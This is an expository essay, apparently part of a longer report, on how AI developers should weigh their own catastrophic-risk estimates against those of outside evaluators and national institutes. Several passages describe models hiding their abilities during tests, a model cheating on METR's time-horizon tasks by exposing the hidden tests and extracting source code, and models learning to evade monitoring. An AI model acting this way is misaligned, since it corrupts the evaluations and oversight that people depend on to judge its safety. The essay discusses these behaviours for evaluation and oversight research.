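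The main argument for replacing your own estimate with an authority's is that if the authority has a better track record, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, that an institute classifies 90% of models correctly, and that the developer's staff classify 70% correctly. Each is equally accurate on dangerous and safe models, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the institute is right 79% of the time. A developer that always follows the institute is right about 90% of models, but one that sides with its staff in half of the disagreements is right about only 80%.

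This is a good reason for a developer not to overrule an institute whenever its own staff feel confident. But a launch decision also depends on how likely the institute is to be wrong, and the staff's opinion is evidence about that. With the losses from the earlier example, the developer should release a model only if the chance of danger is below about 4.8%. A model that the institute calls safe still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a developer that relies only on the institute's view will withhold every model. If the developer combines both views, the chance of danger for a model the institute calls safe is 4.5% when the staff agree and 21% when they don't. It can then release the models that both call safe.

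Lange objects to people replacing their own reasons with an authority's judgment, mostly because the authority may not have considered everything they know, and because people who have given up their own reasons will find it harder to notice that they trusted the wrong authority. He proposes that people defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if the question is outside the authority's tested area, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the authority probably didn't consider. A developer will almost always have such reasons, and will often face disagreement between comparably reliable authorities, because its own staff may be one. So under this rule, most people would defer, but a developer would usually combine the estimates.

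Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that policymakers who aren't experts should do something closer to replacing their own estimate with the expert's. Suppose a weather app reports a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. To treat the report as ordinary evidence, you would need a prior view of how likely a hurricane was, and of how likely the app was to report exactly 30% if one were coming. Most people have no such views, and it's unclear why their guesses should affect the answer. Roussos thinks they should simply adopt the 30%. The expert's figures may not match how often such events happen, but people who don't know which way the errors go should still expect to do better with those figures than with their own ignorant guess.

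A developer's chief executive may be in much the same position when reading a technical report. But Roussos concedes that this kind of deference can't resolve disagreements between experts, so a chief executive can't use it to settle a difference between their own staff's estimate and an outside institute's.

### Combining separate evidence

When each side has evidence that the other lacks, the best estimate can lie outside the range between their two figures. Suppose that before anyone tests a model, both sides put the odds that it is dangerous at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Each side then updates these odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of its evidence. The developer's evidence has a ratio of 6, so its odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. The evaluator's has a ratio of 9, so its odds become 9 to 9, or 50%.

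If the two bodies of evidence are independent given the truth, someone who had both would multiply by both ratios:

(1/9) × 6 × 9 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 equal a probability of 86%. "Independent given the truth" means that if you already knew whether the model was dangerous, learning what the developer found wouldn't help you predict what the evaluator found.

The average of the two estimates is 45%, which is far too low. The weighted average described earlier can't produce 86% either, because it always falls between the two estimates. The developer and the evaluator have each found a separate reason to be more worried than they were at the start, but averaging treats the developer's lower estimate as a reason to be less worried than the evaluator is. Deferring to the evaluator would also give too low a figure.

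Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy and argue that any rule for combining opinions should allow for it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, accept averaging as a fair procedure for a group but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. For that, they recommend one of two methods that multiply probabilities, depending on whether the group's members have shared or private information.

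The two final estimates aren't enough to work out the answer. The developer also needs to know where each side started, as Dietrich argues in work on group belief. If everyone in a group puts a claim at 70%, and most of them started lower, most of them have found evidence for the claim, and the group should be more than 70% confident. When both sides started from the same odds, the combined odds are

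developer's odds × evaluator's odds ÷ starting odds

In the example, the combined odds are (6/9 × 1) ÷ (1/9) = 6. But if both had started from 70% and come down to 40% and 50%, each would have found evidence that the model was safe, and their combined estimate would be 22%, lower than either figure.

*No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that a developer cannot consistently follow the simpler policy of matching either of two institutes when it hears from only one and averaging their estimates when it hears from both. Suppose the developer has heard only the first institute's estimate and matches it, knowing that it will average the two once it hears the second. It must then expect the second estimate to equal the first on average, because otherwise it would already expect to change its mind. The same reasoning applies if it has heard only the second institute's estimate, and both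 conditions can hold only if the institutes never disagree.

### What changes when the evidence overlaps

The 86% counts everything once only if the two sides have separate evidence. Suppose instead that they both rely partly on the same test. Multiplying 6 by 9 then counts that test twice, so the developer has to divide by the likelihood ratio of the shared part, which we can call *c*:

combined odds = (1/9) × 6 × 9 ÷ *c*

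If what remains on each side is independent given the truth, the answers are:

| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Combined chance of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing useful shared) | 86% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 6 (all of the developer's evidence) | 50% |

In the last row, the evaluator has all the developer's evidence and some of its own, so the combined estimate is the evaluator's 50% and the developer should defer completely. The developer has more reason to combine the estimates, rather than defer, as its separate evidence becomes stronger. *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004) gives a more complex rule for groups whose members' information overlaps in any pattern.

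Two tests can also fail to be independent when neither side has seen the other's results, because both may have the same weakness. Suppose the developer and the institute each run their own version of the earlier test, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, on 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. If the two tests make independent mistakes, 4 dangerous models and 729 safe ones pass both, so a model that passes both has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

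But suppose the 20 dangerous models that pass the first test do so because they recognise tests and hide their abilities. They will probably pass the second test too. If they all do, and false alarms are still independent, 20 of the 749 models that pass both tests are dangerous, or 2.7%. This is about five times the figure for independent tests, and slightly higher than the 2.4% after the first test alone, because the second test removes some safe models and no dangerous ones. A developer that treats an institute's agreement as independent confirmation could therefore be much too confident.

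### When the evidence has to stay secret

A developer can use an estimate based on both its own evidence and a national institute's, even if only the developer shares what it has. The institute may hold intelligence that it can't show to a company, and the developer may not want to reveal how it trained a model. But if the developer gives its records to the institute in confidence, the institute can produce an estimate from both sets of evidence. The developer can then adopt that estimate without seeing the intelligence, though it has to trust the institute's judgement. The external reviewers who see Anthropic's Risk Reports with few or no redactions may be closer to the institute's position than evaluators who can only test the finished model.

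If neither side can share its evidence, they can still tell each other how much it changed their estimates. An institute that reports raising its estimate from 10% to 50% reveals that its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, without revealing what the evidence is. The two sides can also compare lists of the kinds of tests and sources they used, without the results, to see how much their evidence overlaps.

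Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss a method called upco, in which people multiply their probabilities together and then rescale them to add up to one. They cite a result of Dietrich's that, for opinions about an objective chance, this effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own. For example, of the two teams from the last section that tested a model on a hacking task, one saw no successes in 8 attempts and the other saw 9 in 98, and each put the chance of success on the next attempt at 10%. If they multiply their probabilities for each possible success rate and rescale, they get exactly what they would believe after seeing 9 successes in 106 attempts, without sharing any logs. Their estimate for the next attempt falls to 9.3%.

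To combine their estimates this way, the teams have to share their probabilities for the whole range of success rates. Applying the method to a single figure can give a badly wrong answer. If the developer and the institute had both started from a 10% chance of danger and learned nothing, multiplying their odds would give a chance of about 1.2%, when the correct answer is still 10%.

Sometimes the institute will report only a number and not its evidence. Suppose the developer estimates a 40% chance of danger from its own evidence, the institute reports 50%, and the developer thinks the institute's estimate was between 5% and 20% before it saw any evidence. If their evidence is separate, the combined chance of danger is between 73% and 93%. If the institute had already used all of the developer's evidence, the chance would be 50%. All of these are far above the 4.8% at which the developer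 should withhold the model, so it can decide without seeing the institute's evidence.

Whether the two sides have separate evidence matters much more when both are fairly reassured. Suppose both started from a 10% chance of danger and now report 6%. If their evidence is separate, the combined chance is 3.5%, and the developer should release the model. If they relied on the same evidence, the chance is still 6%, and the developer should withhold it. A developer that can't find out which is true should release the model only if it thinks the evidence has at least about an even chance of being separate.

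## How the relevance and reliability of evidence are judged

In the examples so far, the developer knew how often its tests gave the right answer. Nobody knows this for tests of catastrophic risk, so developers and institutes have to judge how informative a test is from what it measures.

### Why a lot of evidence can have little weight

Suppose a developer tests its model on 10,000 textbook biology questions, and the model answers 95% correctly. With that many questions, the score is a very precise measure of how well the model answers textbook biology questions. But it is almost no evidence about whether the model is dangerous if nearly every modern model would do as well, whether or not it could help someone make a weapon. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so someone who put the odds of danger at 1 to 9 before the test should still put them at about 1 to 9 afterward.

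Relevance is how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of the outcome, while reliability is how far you can trust a test to report what is the case. Suppose 90% of dangerous models can complete a certain hacking task, and 30% of safe ones can. If you knew for sure that a model could complete it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.3 = 3. But if the test gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the ratio for a reported success is

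(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.74/0.38 ≈ 1.9

Even if the test never made a mistake, the ratio would still be no higher than 3. To get stronger evidence of danger, the developer would need a task that fewer safe models can complete.

Running more tests has a similar limit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would pass every test of a certain kind, perhaps because it hides its abilities. Otherwise, each test has a 50% chance of catching it. Safe models always pass, and before testing, the developer estimates a 10% chance that its model is dangerous.

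| Tests passed in a row | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.2% |

Running 100 tests instead of 10 barely lowers the figure, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how much evidence the developer has. The developer can lower the figure further only by finding out whether the model would hide its abilities.

### From a test score to a catastrophe

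The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Suppose a new model scores only 10%, and its developer concludes that releasing it won't help anyone cause an epidemic. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind conclusions like this one.

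The developer first has to assume that its elicitation was adequate, meaning that 10% is about the best the model can do. Its testers might have missed a better prompt or extra training that would raise the score. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for misuse if they have better access than the public, such as to a version of the model without safety training that they can train further. They don't see how anyone can currently justify it for a model that might cause harm on its own, because evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities.

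The developer must also assume that recognising the test didn't make the model do worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw it reason about the evaluation environment, with substantial awareness of its situation. A model needs this kind of awareness to underperform on purpose, but METR's observation doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol did this.

Interpreting the score also requires assuming that the questions represent the dangerous task. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails these questions would also be unable to help with a real attack, and an attacker might find a route that doesn't need this kind of troubleshooting. Treating a high score as alarming instead assumes that a model able to answer the questions could also help someone do the work. The same test can therefore be good evidence of safety and poor evidence of danger, or the reverse. Interpreting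 a high score also doesn't require assuming that elicitation was good or that the model tried its best, since a model can't score above its abilities unless it cheats or has already seen the answers.

Finally, the developer has to assume that it has thought of every important way the model could cause harm. A model that knows little virology may still be good at hacking. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to list every route that human attackers would find, though this is difficult if the attackers include governments. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, which may find routes that no person has considered.

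Suppose a dangerous model would pass every test if any of these four assumptions were false. If each assumption has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is a 19% chance that at least one is false, which is close to the 20% in the table. If each has a 90% chance, that figure rises to 34%, and no number of passed tests could bring the chance of danger below 3.7%. A correct conclusion about what the model can do still doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

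Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, to have outside experts review them, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart also say that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of this rule could stop much of the work on the most capable models. A developer could still publish its assumptions without accepting the rule, and an institute that disagreed with the developer's estimate could then say which assumption it doubted.

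### A time horizon that depends on the scoring

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

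When METR tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that its final answer had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

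| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a model steals an answer, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have written the program, so scoring the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Scoring them as successes makes little sense for measuring how well the model can do research. But the cheating may be METR's most relevant finding for judging whether the model could get around its developer's controls.

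METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR's own time-horizon test contributed little to this conclusion. It relied mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it inferred that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI's scores being accurate and on progress not having suddenly sped up.

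Time horizons can be imprecise even without cheating. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its abilities.

Critics also dispute how relevant the tasks are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers or threaten humanity. That seems too strong, because a model that can't do the simplified tasks will probably fail at messier real ones too. A short time horizon is therefore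 some evidence of safety, though a long one is harder to interpret. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that the tasks models can manage in real research are much shorter than the benchmark suggests.

METR has since widened its tests to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A task like this is closer to real research, but people have to score it, so it may be more relevant and less reliable than a task a computer can mark.

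METR was also reassured about OpenAI by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that a company that notices cheating and concealment would probably also notice something worse. It added that it might become more worried if future models behaved much better, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

Suppose a well-behaved model has a 90% chance of a clean record. If a badly behaved model has only a 20% chance of one, because it can't hide what it does, a clean record is 4.5 times as probable for the well-behaved model. If badly behaved models learn to hide what they do and their chance rises to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The developer would see the same clean record in both cases, but in the second it would be almost no evidence that the model is well behaved. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which case they are in by testing a model before release, and would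 need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether AI helps beginners with dangerous work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

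The trial was well designed to avoid bias. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. But nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much rarer or more than twice as common. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculate that, at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

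The counts are still some evidence. Given nine successes in total, a split of 4 and 5 is about 2.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of success, and about 6 times as probable as if it triples them. Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling were equally likely should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. That is a modest change for such an expensive experiment, though the trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect.

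Other results from the trial hint that AI did help. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less reliable than the main result.

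The trial's relevance to newer models depends on why people failed. On one task, joining pieces of DNA, Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed for lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes the 2025 models made. They can't tell whether the people with the wrong pieces would have failed anyway, but their findings make the trial much less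 reassuring about current models.

Computer-based tests have produced more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This result is far clearer than the laboratory result, but the tasks involved no physical laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests may overestimate how much AI helps untrained people, while their own trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve. In that trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

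A catastrophe might also depend on one unusually capable attacker, and an average over 77 volunteers is weak evidence of what that person could do. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real attack harder than the trial's success rates suggest.

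### Grading evidence in food safety and climate science

The European Food Safety Authority advises the European Union on risks in food. Under its 2017 guidance on weighing evidence, assessors sort the evidence into groups, weigh each group and then combine them to answer a specific question. They judge a piece of evidence's reliability by how accurate and precise it is. To judge its relevance, they ask how much it would help to answer the question if it were completely reliable. They also consider consistency, meaning whether different pieces of evidence are compatible. Applied to the studies above, reliability and relevance might look like this:

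| Evidence | Reliability | Relevance to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Little bias, but imprecise | Real laboratory work, but models from 2025 |
| Computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues | More precise | Biological knowledge, but no laboratory work |
| METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | Very sensitive to how METR scores cheating | Software work, but simpler than real research |

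The first two studies seem inconsistent, but both could be right, because AI may help beginners a lot with answering questions and only a little with laboratory work. An assessor who treated the disagreement as a sign that one study was faulty would miss this. The guidance lets assessors combine the grades using anything from a reasoned judgement to a full calculation, so two competent teams could give the same grades and still reach different conclusions.

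In 2010 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave its authors a scale that rates the quality of evidence separately from agreement. Authors describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both to choose one of five levels of confidence. They report probability separately, using terms such as "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%. Confidence on this scale is therefore closer to Keynes's weight than to probability.

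On this scale, robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the least. The evidence about whether AI helps beginners to make a virus would probably count as limited, with low agreement. The guidance has no fixed rule for comparing limited evidence that experts interpret the same way with robust evidence that they dispute, so authors have to use their own judgment. High agreement can be misleading if all the experts have read the same few studies.

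### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear engineers have used them for decades, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident someone should be in a small part of one, which argued that a model couldn't help much with cyberattacks. The argument had seven components, and the conclusion needed all of them. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, someone would have to be 99.3% confident in each component:

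0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3%, especially for claims about the future, and a full safety case would have many more components. They know of no standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that most risk standards for AI predate today's general-purpose systems, which may partly explain the lack of guidelines.

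Developers might do better with several different arguments for the same claim. Suppose two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound. If the claim needs both, it has only a 64% chance of adequate support, but if either is enough, the chance is 96%. A developer can also be more confident in a weaker claim. It is easier to show that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing a certain amount of damage than to show that it poses no risk.

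A confidence figure like 95% applies to the argument, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A developer that is 95% confident in its case for safety therefore doesn't necessarily put the chance of danger at 5%. If an institute reports 80% confidence in a case for a stronger claim, the two figures don't show which side has better evidence.

Someone still has to decide how much confidence to place in each component. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as a panel of experts, because other people could then repeat the process and see how it produced each number. Repeating it would show whether the answers were stable, but stable answers could still be wrong if the models all shared the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company look for flaws in the argument.

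Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on developers failing to find problems in a finished model. They note that aircraft are safe because of engineers' careful decisions throughout the design process, as well as successful test flights. A safety case that ignores such decisions can become "paper safety", an exercise that only approves what a company has already decided to do. Their objection is strongest where a dangerous model would probably pass the tests anyway, because finding no problems is then almost as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Records of how the developer trained the model, and what it changed when something went wrong, can strengthen the safety case in ways that further tests would not.

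### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses his three-part split of an expert's confidence to define belief and plausibility. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too. If you assume that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

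The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, and it would disappear if you turned the die over and looked at the other sides. It might therefore seem that a developer could rely on whichever estimate has the smaller gap. But this becomes difficult when an estimate combines several people's views. Lohn imagines two independent experts, who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. What they think about the remaining 85% and 80% makes a large difference:

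| What the experts think about the rest | Rule for combining them | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's weight is on catastrophe and the other's is on no catastrophe. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives catastrophe a probability of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which raises the plausibility of catastrophe to 32%.

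Lohn admits that different rules give very different answers, which is an important shortcoming, and he says that no rule is always best. He also doubts that experts can state their ignorance accurately, which they have practiced less than giving probabilities. His approach still helps identify what two people disagree about, because a developer can use it to ask an institute whether its 2% estimate reflects evidence of danger or a lack of evidence about safety.

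### Can anyone rank two bodies of evidence?

Safety cases and belief functions can produce a single number for each body of evidence, which allows bodies of evidence to be ranked, but the ranking depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle. For example, Lohn's two confident experts have a combined ignorance of 29% under Yager's rule and none under Dempster's. A third expert who reports 10% ignorance would therefore seem to know more than the other two together under Yager's rule, but less under Dempster's.

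The food and climate methods don't usually produce a single ranking, which would hide the judgments involved. People still have to decide how much precision to give up for relevance, which studies to treat as separate evidence, and how quickly a result about old models goes out of date. The developer and the institute could agree on how to grade each kind of evidence before either sees the results, so that these choices don't depend on who wants to launch.

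These choices are unnecessary when one body of evidence is at least as good as the other in every respect. Suppose an institute repeated the laboratory trial with current models and about 350 people in each group. If the success rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, the new trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would be more precise than the 2025 trial and more relevant to current models, with the same protection against bias. A developer that had only the 2025 trial should then prefer the institute's evidence on this question, however it weighed precision against relevance.

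## What developers, outside evaluators and national bodies each know

The third premise of the argument is that the external estimate is based on more relevant evidence than the developer's own estimate. Developers, evaluators and governments hold different kinds of evidence, so this may be true for some risks but not others.

| Kind of evidence | Who has the most | What the others usually get |
|---|---|---|
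| Training data and methods | The developer | Selected records or written assurances |
| Unreleased models | The developer | Limited testing of some of them |
| Internal use of AI | The developer | Interviews and samples of records |
| Logs of misuse and incidents | The developer, and sometimes the victim | What the developer discloses |
| Safeguards | The developer | Attempts to break them |
| Comparison across developers | Evaluators who work with several companies | Published scores |
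| Secret intelligence about attackers | National bodies | What governments choose to share |
| Society's defences | Nobody has the whole picture | Their own part of it |

### What the company sees first

Developers have most of the evidence in the first five rows because they build and run the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, identified gaps in what companies disclose about their data acquisition, security, pre-release testing and impact after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Developers that share more usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence what outsiders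 examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

Anthropic has used this advantage as an argument for letting evaluators in. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company points out that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, which is why regulators place examiners inside banks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators decide which banks to examine, while AI companies choose their own evaluators. But if Anthropic is right about how much a company knows, the third premise is false for most outsiders until they have inside access.

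### What outsiders can add

Developers normally can't look inside their competitors, but an evaluator that works with several developers can compare what it finds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run during those months, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. These agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and METR wanted to know whether they might deliberately cause harm within the company. The companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning these models write out before they act, and review non-public evidence about how the companies control them. METR gave each company a private report. Each company could decide which of its secrets METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version.

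A developer could learn from evidence like this that its monitoring is weaker than everyone else's, which it couldn't learn from its own records. The evidence is less useful for judging the absolute level of risk, since all four companies might share a weakness.

National bodies may know who wants to carry out an attack and what obstacles they face. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts that outside assessment may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. But nobody outside government can check how good the classified evidence is. If a national body tells a developer that its intelligence has made it more worried, the developer doesn't know whether this reflects one informant or ten years of surveillance.

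Outsiders can also have better skills than the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the user's session. At first it thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless, but it later found a way around them that worked about half the time. OpenAI had missed this attack despite knowing more about its own product. CAISI's success also depended on early access from OpenAI, which let it learn how the system worked.

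That access is voluntary. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported, citing people who had spoken to the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before, so it could still extrapolate from older models. But an estimate based on an older model carries much less weight than one based on tests of the new model.

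Evidence about society's defences is probably the most neglected, such as how quickly hospitals would notice an unusual outbreak or how quickly companies would fix a flaw that attackers were using. Developers don't control these things and evaluators rarely test them. Brundage and colleagues note that neither companies nor evaluators usually publish a substantial threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm and how. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms after release, which would help, though reports of small incidents may be weak evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

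### How access limits an evaluator's conclusions

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an outside audit can support. Their levels apply to the company as a whole as well as to its models:

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; remote testing of a model and a few internal documents | Hidden systems, abilities that are hard to elicit, practice that differs from the paperwork |
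| 2: moderate | At least several months; samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade inspection |

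Auditors at Level 1 have to accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded this level as the best current practice, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach it. They thought Level 2 could become feasible by mid-2026, but Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They estimate, very roughly, that a Level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the richest developers.

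Evaluators with little access are more likely to make what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which they examine one part of a company correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an evaluator might test the company's best-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one with wider permissions. The company might also loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the test. Sometimes each component is safe but the combination isn't. A company could also protect its public product well but store the model carelessly, so that thieves could copy it and run it without safeguards. Thieves have already stolen research-related secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

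Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem, and half of all such problems lie outside the system that the evaluator examines. Even if the evaluator never misses a problem inside that system, a clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

When an outside evaluator has had little access to a model, the developer has more reason to defer to an alarming estimate than to a reassuring one. If an evaluator with three weeks of remote access finds that the model can carry out a dangerous attack, the model has that ability whatever the training records show, although the developer may know of a safeguard that would contain it. But if the same evaluator finds nothing, the developer may know of many things the evaluator didn't test.

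### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

A dispute about the speed of Anthropic's research shows most clearly what difference access makes. Faster research affects catastrophic risk through how soon dangerous abilities arrive and how much time is left to test for them. Anthropic's own threshold is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

In May, METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people who used its model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration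 at an earlier stage of automation. This was mostly a disagreement about judgement in Elga's sense, because METR didn't need more data than Anthropic to notice that the survey was weak.

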